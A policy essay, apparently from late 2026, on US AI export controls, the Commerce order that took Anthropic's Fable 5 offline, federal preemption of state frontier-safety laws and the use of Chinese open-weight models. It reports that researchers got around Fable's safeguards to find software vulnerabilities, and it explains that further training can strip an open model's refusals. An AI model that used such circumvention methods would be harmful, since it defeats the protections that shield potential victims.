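In his testimony, Feith asked whether export controls are inconsistent with light-touch rules at home. He answered that free enterprise had never required Americans to sell their most sensitive technology to hostile powers, and that they would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. On this view, refusing to sell chips to an adversary needs little justification because the adversary has no claim to them, while a rule on American laboratories needs more because it slows the side that hawks want to win.

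The view is coherent, and hawks apply it carefully abroad. Moolenaar approved when the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through subsidiaries outside China. A Chinese company is subject to the CCP's security laws "anywhere in the world", he said in *Moolenaar* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He cares about who controls the buyer, regardless of where the chip is.

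The argument is stronger against a domestic licence that delays training than against a quarterly form, which takes a lawyer a few days. Hawks also have their own reason to want that form. They worry that China will steal model weights, and Biden's order required developers to report how they protected them. Feith himself seems willing to burden American companies when the danger comes from China. He asked Congress to have the Commerce Department secure American data centres against Chinese-made transformers, power inverters and servers, although replacing that equipment could delay the construction that the American lead depends on.

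Safety advocates reply that a dangerous training run is dangerous wherever it happens. Export controls wouldn't help if a laboratory in Texas lost control of a model. This is a strong argument for oversight at home, but taken alone it doesn't justify denying chips to China, because it would treat a careful Chinese developer the same as a careful American one. Silicon Ranch, whose author supports the controls, suggests that the United States could refuse to sell chips to Chinese companies but let them rent computing power, with restrictions to catch dangerous workloads. The Remote Access Security Act takes nearly the opposite approach. Hawks see renting as a gap in the controls, but someone worried about accidents could favor it because it lets Americans supervise how the chips are used.

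Safety advocates can defend both chip controls abroad and compute oversight at home. The US government can inspect a laboratory in California but not one in Hangzhou, so it has to use a cruder tool, chip controls, on the second. This argument only works if the inspections in California take place. Otherwise, the chip controls only give unsupervised American developers an advantage over Chinese ones.

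Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, reject the hawks' position on both chip controls and domestic rules. They argue first that denying China technology has failed, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls. They argue second that domestic rules need not slow developers, since Chinese developers had filed more than 700 AI models with a regulator by the end of 2025 and the industry still moved fast. The second argument is stronger, because a gap can narrow under controls and still be wider than it would have been without them, and Huawei's tiny output suggests that the controls are having an effect.

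### June 2026

Until 2026 the distinction was easy to maintain because the controls applied to chips, which have a physical location. The government then applied the distinction to AI models that people use over the internet.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Concern about hacking prompted Trump to sign an executive order on 2 June asking developers to let the government examine such models for up to 30 days before wider release. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how he had planned to sign a broader version in May but held back, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology figures. The final order imposed no licensing and made participation voluntary. It also dropped compute as the test for which models to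 cover. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that agencies would instead use classified measurements of models' cyber abilities. That addresses the weakness of a fixed FLOP threshold, but officials can only measure a model after someone has trained it, so they lose the early warning that a compute report gives.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. The two share one model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. On 11 June Feith told senators that export controls and light-touch rules go together. The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either product. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff.

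Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters (2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single unnamed source for a further reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Mythos.

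Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger, reporting that weaker models Anthropic tested could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, keeping Fable from foreigners denied China very little that it didn't already have, at least with respect to the Amazon technique. The suspected access to Mythos would be more serious, because Mythos lacks Fable's strongest safeguards.

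The Commerce Department let some partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

### Whether access is an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Export regulations also allow BIS to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Commerce has often sent similar private letters to chip companies about particular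 Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but a letter covering all foreigners, anywhere in the world, was new.

Anthropic was probably not exporting anything. A person who uses Fable sends a request and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act makes the government's position harder to defend, because Congress would have little need to give Commerce power over remote access if Commerce already had it.

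Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the reply the government could make that access might amount to a slow release of the technology, since users can distil a model through its answers. But export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that if that possibility doesn't count as a release, distillation probably shouldn't either. It also notes that the rescinded diffusion rule would have given Commerce a control category for model weights.

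An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Four House members, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick to explain his authority and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

### A request to OpenAI

The government treated OpenAI more gently. OpenAI showed officials its GPT-5.6 models before launch and, at the government's request, released them on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI described this as a short-term step that should not become "the long-term default". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the models while OpenAI engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions.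 The White House then cleared a general launch for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

The GPT-5.6 review was domestic oversight with hardly any foreign element. The government asked an American company to keep the model from most Americans until officials had tested it, and the company agreed two weeks after seeing a competitor forced to withdraw its newest models overnight. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, Adam Thierer, who opposes most AI regulation, said the review process was "not voluntary at all." He was talking about the forced withdrawal of Fable, but his description also fits GPT-5.6 fairly well.

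### Who approved

The order's loudest defenders came from the tech right, including Marc Andreessen and Sacks, who had both attacked Biden's rules. According to *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, accused them of intellectual dishonesty. In *American Government Takes Down Claude*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who worries about catastrophe from AI, pointed out that the order was also inconsistent with the same administration's relaxing of controls on chip sales to China. It had allowed exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025 and of the stronger H200 that December.

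Republicans who work on security were lukewarm about the order. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* (2026) reports that Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a national security issue but warned against hurting American companies and allies. Senator Mike Rounds, who leads a subcommittee on cybersecurity, withheld judgment until he had a briefing. Moolenaar announced the cloud bill two weeks after the order, and his announcement dealt with rented chips and did not mention Fable.

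Some specialists on competition with China thought the order had backfired. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the commerce secretary, predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* that much of the world would now lean towards Chinese open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the ban also locked out most of the laboratories' own engineers, because up to 70% of technical staff at leading firms were born abroad. That overstates the effect, because the order exempted permanent residents and naturalised citizens.

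Safety advocates saw value in the power but had concerns about how the government had used it. Americans for Responsible Innovation said officials should not make such decisions "impulsively" or out of political favouritism. At the time, Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* was more sympathetic to the government. It argued that if users could easily get past Fable's safeguards, the model might pose the sort of risk that would justify government action against any other technology. It added that a government willing to block a hacking tool could also stop companies from fully automating AI research.

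Mowshowitz disliked the order but saw one benefit. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, he noted that it went far beyond anything most safety advocates had dared to propose, so nobody could still say the government would never act.

The episode made the hawks' distinction harder to maintain. A rule written to keep technology from foreigners also took it away from Americans, because people in any country can use a model on a server. Peter Swire, a former adviser to two Democratic presidents, told Scientific American that the government had wanted this result all along. Even if he is wrong about the motive, a ban on foreign users can spare Americans only if the company knows who its users are. Identity checks like those in Gottheimer's first draft would make such a ban easier to enforce, but they would also give Washington more power over American AI companies.

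### The defence bill

Congress has handled chip controls and AI safety separately. Feith told the Senate that the three chip bills lawmakers are trying to attach to the annual defence bill form an "interlocking and complementary" package with the Remote Access Security Act and a bill to share information about distillation. Each bill would close a route by which American technology reaches China, but none would require American developers to report training runs or test models before release.

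Part of the reason is that different Senate committees handle the two issues. Export controls belong to the Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, came to support the chip measures in December. Rules for the AI industry mostly go to the Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz, who wants fewer of them. Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which went to the Commerce Committee in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation. A House draft, the Great American AI Act, would require independent audits of frontier developers, but it ties the audits to limits on state AI laws, and many safety advocates oppose those limits.

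The defence bill also has the advantage that Congress passes one every year. Safety advocates who want the chip measures can therefore help the hawks pass them this winter. They would still need another bill, and the support of mostly different Republicans, to get oversight at home.

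## Federal preemption of state AI safety laws

While Congress has argued over how to oversee American AI companies, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Since 2025 the White House and its allies in Congress have tried several times to override laws like these, usually citing China as a reason.

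Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. Congress can do this for almost anything sold across state lines, so the dispute is mostly about what would replace the state rules. Under a moratorium, states must stop enforcing their AI laws, and no federal rule replaces them. Under a ceiling, Congress writes its own safety rule and forbids states to add to it. Under a floor, Congress sets a minimum that every developer must meet and lets states demand more. Politicians who call for "one national standard" may mean either a moratorium or a ceiling, and the difference matters a great deal to people worried about catastrophe.

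### What the states require

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State legislators then shifted from liability towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. Newsom signed the result, SB 53, in September 2025.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, which Brookings calls the law's core requirement. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24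 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, borrows much of California's text. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds independent audits.

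These laws let developers train and release models without a state official's approval. They may even require too little. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a legal researcher who works on catastrophic risk, pointed out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare plan in general terms. California has no realistic way to make the company say more.

### The argument from China

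Donald Trump argued in a social media post on 18 November 2025 that the United States needed one federal standard instead of 50 state regimes, or "China will easily catch us in the AI race". He assumed that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies, that Chinese companies face fewer rules, that the delay would be long enough to affect the race, and that a single national standard would remove that delay.

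As of 2026, three states have frontier safety laws, rather than the assumed 50. Bullock found their transparency provisions substantially identical, and KPMG (2026), which advises companies on compliance, suggested that they could become a national standard in practice. A developer can use most of one safety plan in all three states.

There are few reliable estimates of what state AI safety laws cost companies. Opponents of these laws often cite estimates for privacy laws instead. In 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. But frontier safety laws apply to far fewer companies, perhaps a dozen, than privacy laws, which cover almost every business that keeps customer records.

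The cost of complying with state AI laws depends on how many states have their own distinct rules. Suppose each such state requires a developer to hire ten extra employees at $400,000 a year, or $4 million in total. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI would spend 1.2% of that budget on complying with three states' rules and 20% on complying with fifty. People who worry about a patchwork are therefore predicting that many more states will legislate and that their laws will diverge. They could be right, since state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but most of those bills had nothing to do with frontier safety.

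Some state laws outside frontier safety are better evidence for the complaint. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size, from start-ups to OpenAI, to post summaries of their training data. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains a federal bill and gives the lack of a size threshold as a reason to override the California law. Small companies may struggle with such a rule, but they are unlikely to decide a race to superintelligence.

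The federal government has so far delayed AI models more than the states have. The Commerce Department's export order kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026, and the White House's review delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days. California's law does not impose this kind of delay.

### China's own rules

China's companies face a stricter gate than California's before they can release a model to the public. Since August 2023, anyone offering a generative AI service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard from February 2024 spells out the tests:

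- The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. When it samples 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer, some of them about China's political system, so a developer cannot pass by making the model silent on politics.
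- The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords.

China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the total at more than 700 a year later, which works out to about one new registration a day if the two counts cover the same thing. So the system can handle volume, despite Baidu's six-month wait. China has also gone further than some American states on labelling. It has required labels on AI-generated content nationwide since September 2025, while federal preemption bills would partly cancel a California law on watermarks.

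But the Chinese tests are mainly about speech. The list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values" and goes on to discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights. The rules also exempt models that companies don't offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a very dangerous system for internal use without registering it, while SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use as well.

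So the claim that Chinese companies face less regulation is wrong about chatbots but could well be right about the frontier research that hawks worry about most. Even so, it barely strengthens the case against SB 53, because companies need so little time to comply with it.

### The moratorium, May to July 2025

On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. Bullock describes the clause as replacing the state laws with "essentially nothing". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were still bills at the time, and the clause would have barred both states from enforcing them.

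John Moolenaar's vote for the package is weak evidence of his view of the clause. Nearly every House Republican voted for the package, and one of them, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium to fit the budget rules. Under his version, states that wanted money from a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. He argued for it partly by citing competition with China. Josh Hawley, whose bill to cut American AI off from China was among the harshest that year, opposed it. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who had helped found a committee to warn Americans about the threat from China. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had ordered a Chinese-owned seed company to sell its farmland in her state, led 17 Republican governors in a letter against it.

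Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican with a long record of bills against Chinese technology companies, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists' likenesses. She withdrew her support the next day because she thought the exceptions were too weak. Her withdrawal decided the outcome, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Tom Cotton, Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts, who have each led a chip bill, all voted to remove the preemption provision. Their votes alone don't establish that they opposed it, because Cruz voted the same way once the deal had collapsed. Senators' statements before the vote are better evidence, and in those Hawley and Cruz took opposite sides.

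### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders in the House tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. Trump's post about China was part of that campaign. Sanders again told Congress to drop the plan. Ron DeSantis, the Florida governor who had signed a law restricting land purchases by Chinese citizens, called the plan a subsidy to big technology companies. Hawley and Bannon also opposed it, and 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it.

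By early December the House leadership had given up on including the tech right's preemption proposal in the defence bill. Negotiators also left out the hawks' main chip measure, Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It opened by describing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. Three days earlier, Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. A hawk who took the race argument seriously would have put blocking chip sales ahead of fighting state laws, since better chips help a Chinese developer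 far more than a California reporting rule does.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned, and only Congress or a court could override it. Bannon dismissed the order as unenforceable, while Cruz supported it.

The White House sent Congress a framework for legislation in March. According to Biometric Update, it would let states keep their powers over fraud, child protection and their own use of AI, but not over AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. This interstate argument is better than the one about 50 sets of rules, because a model trained in California can be misused anywhere and a state has no intelligence agency to track what foreign governments are doing. However, it supports a federal safety rule rather than a moratorium.

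### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of such a rule, the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed private bodies to judge whether their precautions were adequate. In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years.

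Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and lists only two other California laws as preempted. This wording understates the effect, because states could no longer enforce their own versions of the three laws, although their attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

Bullock thought courts would read the clause far more broadly than its sponsors did. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court reasoned that the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same logic, a state law on how chatbots talk to children could be struck down if companies can only comply by retraining their models. Bullock was almost certain that the draft would also override a Texas law against developing AI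 meant to produce child sexual abuse material. Conservatives who care about child safety had broken with Cruz over this problem a year before.

He still called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed. State governments lack the staff to supervise auditors, and auditors paid by AI companies will compete to be lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of weak ones. But he judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good, mainly because it would stop states from responding to new dangers between 2027 and 2029. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, also objected, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

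The sponsors narrowed the clause in their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would bar states only from imposing transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act as the targets, and says that laws protecting minors and rules for companies that deploy AI would remain in force.

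Some critics came to support the FRONTIER Act. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest safety proposal so far. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also backed it, praising it for leaving detailed technical standards to licensed assessors, who can update them. ARI was less satisfied, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the preemption would begin immediately and never expire. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives developers a year after enactment to publish their federal safety plans, so California's publication requirement could lapse up to a year before the federal one began.

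The FRONTIER Act is also much tougher on developers than the laws it would replace. Fines run to $1 million per violation per day. If the Commerce Secretary found an imminent risk of catastrophe, he could suspend a model's development or use for 45 days under a provisional order, then for 90 more under a renewable final order. Before any renewal, that totals about four and a half months. Nathan Lambert estimated in the summer that the entire American lead was three to five months. Someone who opposes SB 53 because it slows American developers competing with China has more reason to oppose this bill, even though the emergency power would rarely apply.

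The narrow clause also poses a problem for the China argument because it would remove three similar laws and leave most of the others. Companies would still face different state rules on chatbots, hiring and deepfakes. Congress would need the broad clause to eliminate those differences, and safety advocates and many conservatives reject it.

Senators were meanwhile drafting their own bill, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block a model's release, and override state AI laws (Stan 2026). On 16 September a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards as a floor. It argued that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI 2026). The signatories ranged from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group.

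On 19 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would do what the coalition asked. The outline includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah's own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow.

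| Proposal | Federal safety rule | State laws it would stop | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | None | Most laws regulating AI | 10 years |
| Cruz–Blackburn version, June 2025 | None | Similar, with exceptions such as child safety | 5 years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development | 3 years |
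| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same, plus emergency orders | Frontier laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | Permanent |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency power | None that are stronger | – |

### Whether hawks want preemption

Cruz, a self-described China hawk, has backed preemption throughout. Hawley and Bannon opposed it in both fights of 2025, as did Sanders, who took concrete measures against Chinese ownership. Blackburn objected to a moratorium that left children unprotected, but in December 2025 she announced her own plan for a single federal rulebook.

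Cotton, Banks, Ricketts and Moolenaar have done the most in Congress for chip controls, but their positions on preemption are harder to determine. Their 2025 votes came either on a huge budget bill or after Cruz had already lost. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, three from each party, and Moolenaar was not among them. The four members' campaigns against China have focused on chips, and a state reporting law does not affect those campaigns.

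Think tanks do not fall neatly into two camps either. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told the Senate that he favours light-touch rules at home, which fits with preemption but doesn't require it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute warns that China has caught up. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), by an AEI colleague who works on domestic policy, examined the three state laws and concluded that mandatory transparency is "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

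Prominent China hawks have taken both sides on preemption, so this record does not support the claim that hawks as a group back it. Those who opposed it mostly talked about children, states' rights and the power of technology companies, and their views on China did not determine their position. The steadiest pressure for preemption has come from the tech right, including David Sacks, who helped shape the executive order. The hawks Hausenloy described as wanting to "Accelerate America" have a reason to support preemption, but those who mainly want to obstruct China gain nothing from it.

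### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Every bill not passed by then expires, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it. Cruz will also lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee.

A moratorium without a federal safety rule now has almost no chance of passing Congress. A ceiling is still possible, since Trahan and two of the FRONTIER Act's other sponsors, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, are Democrats. Peters has praised the bill for replacing a state patchwork with uniform standards, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But Democratic leaders will now decide which bills get a vote, and they can demand stronger safety rules or a floor before allowing one.

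Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats are preparing many AI bills but have yet to agree on how to proceed. One senator wants a select committee on AI, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A federal floor therefore needs either his consent or many Republican votes, and a ceiling needs Democratic votes.

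If neither side compromises, the state laws will remain in place. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the mix of state laws to survive the elections, though they thought the election result could lead to a federal standard. The administration can still sue states under the 2025 order. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets.

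## American open-weight models after DeepSeek

California and New York require developers to have safety plans, and much of what developers promise in them depends on keeping control of a model after its release. A developer with that control can watch for misuse, ban an abusive customer or withdraw the model. One that publishes an open-weight model can do none of these things. Safety advocates have long worried about this, and many China hawks once did too. Since early 2025, though, a growing number of hawks have wanted more American open-weight models because they fear that the rest of the world will otherwise build on Chinese ones.

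### What publishing the weights allows

Users of an open-weight model run a copy on their own or rented machines instead of sending requests to the developer's servers, and they pay only for the computing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the benefits: private data stays with the user, the user can adapt the model to a particular task, and the developer cannot change or retire a model on which a business depends.

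Users adapt a model by training it further on their own examples, and the same process can remove its safeguards. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of refusal. Anyone with the weights can continue the training with examples of compliance. Many developers also run filters that block dangerous requests to a closed model, but someone running the weights on their own computer can leave the filters out.

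After releasing a model's weights, a developer can delete its own files but not the copies on other people's computers, and one person who removes the safeguards can share the result with everyone else. When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, the company could switch the model off for all its users, which would have been impossible if the weights had already been public.

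### From copying to dependence

Until 2025 hawks mostly feared that China would copy American open models, which were then among the best. In 2024 researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army described a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama model. In May of that year John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who led the House China committee, co-sponsored a bill that would have made it easier for the Commerce Department to restrict exports of AI models.

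In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on many tests of reasoning and cost far less to use. The release caused panic in American markets, CyberScoop wrote that spring. DeepSeek's free chatbot app topped the app store rankings, and people used it more than 800 million times in March, according to congressional testimony by Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Other Chinese companies also moved toward open weights. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began to publish the weights of some of its flagships, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI brief on China's open models.

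The House China committee at first focused on the app, which it called a direct channel for gathering intelligence on Americans. That complaint applies less well to the weights, since an American company can run R1 on its own servers without sending DeepSeek anything. The weights raised a different problem. While American open models led, restricting them could deny Chinese developers something useful, but once Chinese models were about as good, programmers who could not get American weights would download Chinese ones instead.

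The Trump administration adopted this reasoning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It lets developers decide whether to publish weights and does not require a safety test first. It directs the government to create favourable conditions for open models, for example by making it easier for start-ups and universities to get computing power. It also directs the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to study whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's line.

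The Energy Department has since launched a programme to promote open models. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill that would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### The House investigation

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and Moolenaar's China committee published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report with a classified annex. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Homeland Security chairman, had opened their inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies handed over documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives,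 and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) explains that they wanted to know, among other things, whether American firms had to choose between expensive closed models from home and cheap, capable ones from China.

The chairmen reached five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track, because a company can download the weights without any dealings with the developer.
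2. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the frontier, and no American open model competes on both price and performance.
3. Chinese developers owe much of their apparent progress to abilities they extracted from American models, and American firms help by selling them training data.
4. Beijing uses open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI, and has begun to make money from them.
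5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss ways in which they behave differently from American ones.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot AI model, and the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model.

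Moolenaar and Garbarino compare American companies' use of Chinese models to their use of Huawei equipment. Small American phone companies bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. An engineer can find a Huawei radio on a tower, but someone who buys software may not know which model it uses, as Cursor's customers discovered.

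But the comparison is much weaker on cost and spying. DoorDash told the committees that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could replace most of the others almost immediately. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of user data reaching China. A company can also keep using weights it has already downloaded, even if the developer changes its terms. A Chinese developer therefore has power over Airbnb mainly through future versions, which it could withhold or charge for.

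Evidence for a deliberate strategy is mixed. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described a plan to combine cheap exports with lasting dependence. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, suggests another motive. Cheap open models can spread quickly through factories and robots, and the data from that use can improve Chinese AI in ways that closed American models may not easily match. But a start-up also has a commercial reason to give away its model, since customers abroad might never try it otherwise. Releasing open models could both serve the companies' commercial interests and please Beijing.

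The committees make 12 recommendations in five groups. The first group, "Build the American Alternative", calls for a national effort on open-weight models. Other groups cover tracing and defence. Among the recommendations, Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", which would tell buyers which models a product contains. The chairmen do not propose forbidding Airbnb to use Qwen, but they would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They would also have the government test such models systematically and penalize developers that illicitly extract American capabilities.

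### How many people use Chinese models

The committees' broadest figure, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), is that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year. This shows strong interest among developers, but downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may download the same model thousands of times and a company can answer millions of requests with a model it downloaded once. Spending is no better a measure, since Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing.

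American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* reports that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, listed more than 113,000 models built from Qwen, more than from Meta's and Google's models combined. Many of those may have hardly any users. The paper also reports that five Chinese models were among the most used each week on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, but its users are probably quicker than most people to switch to a cheap model.

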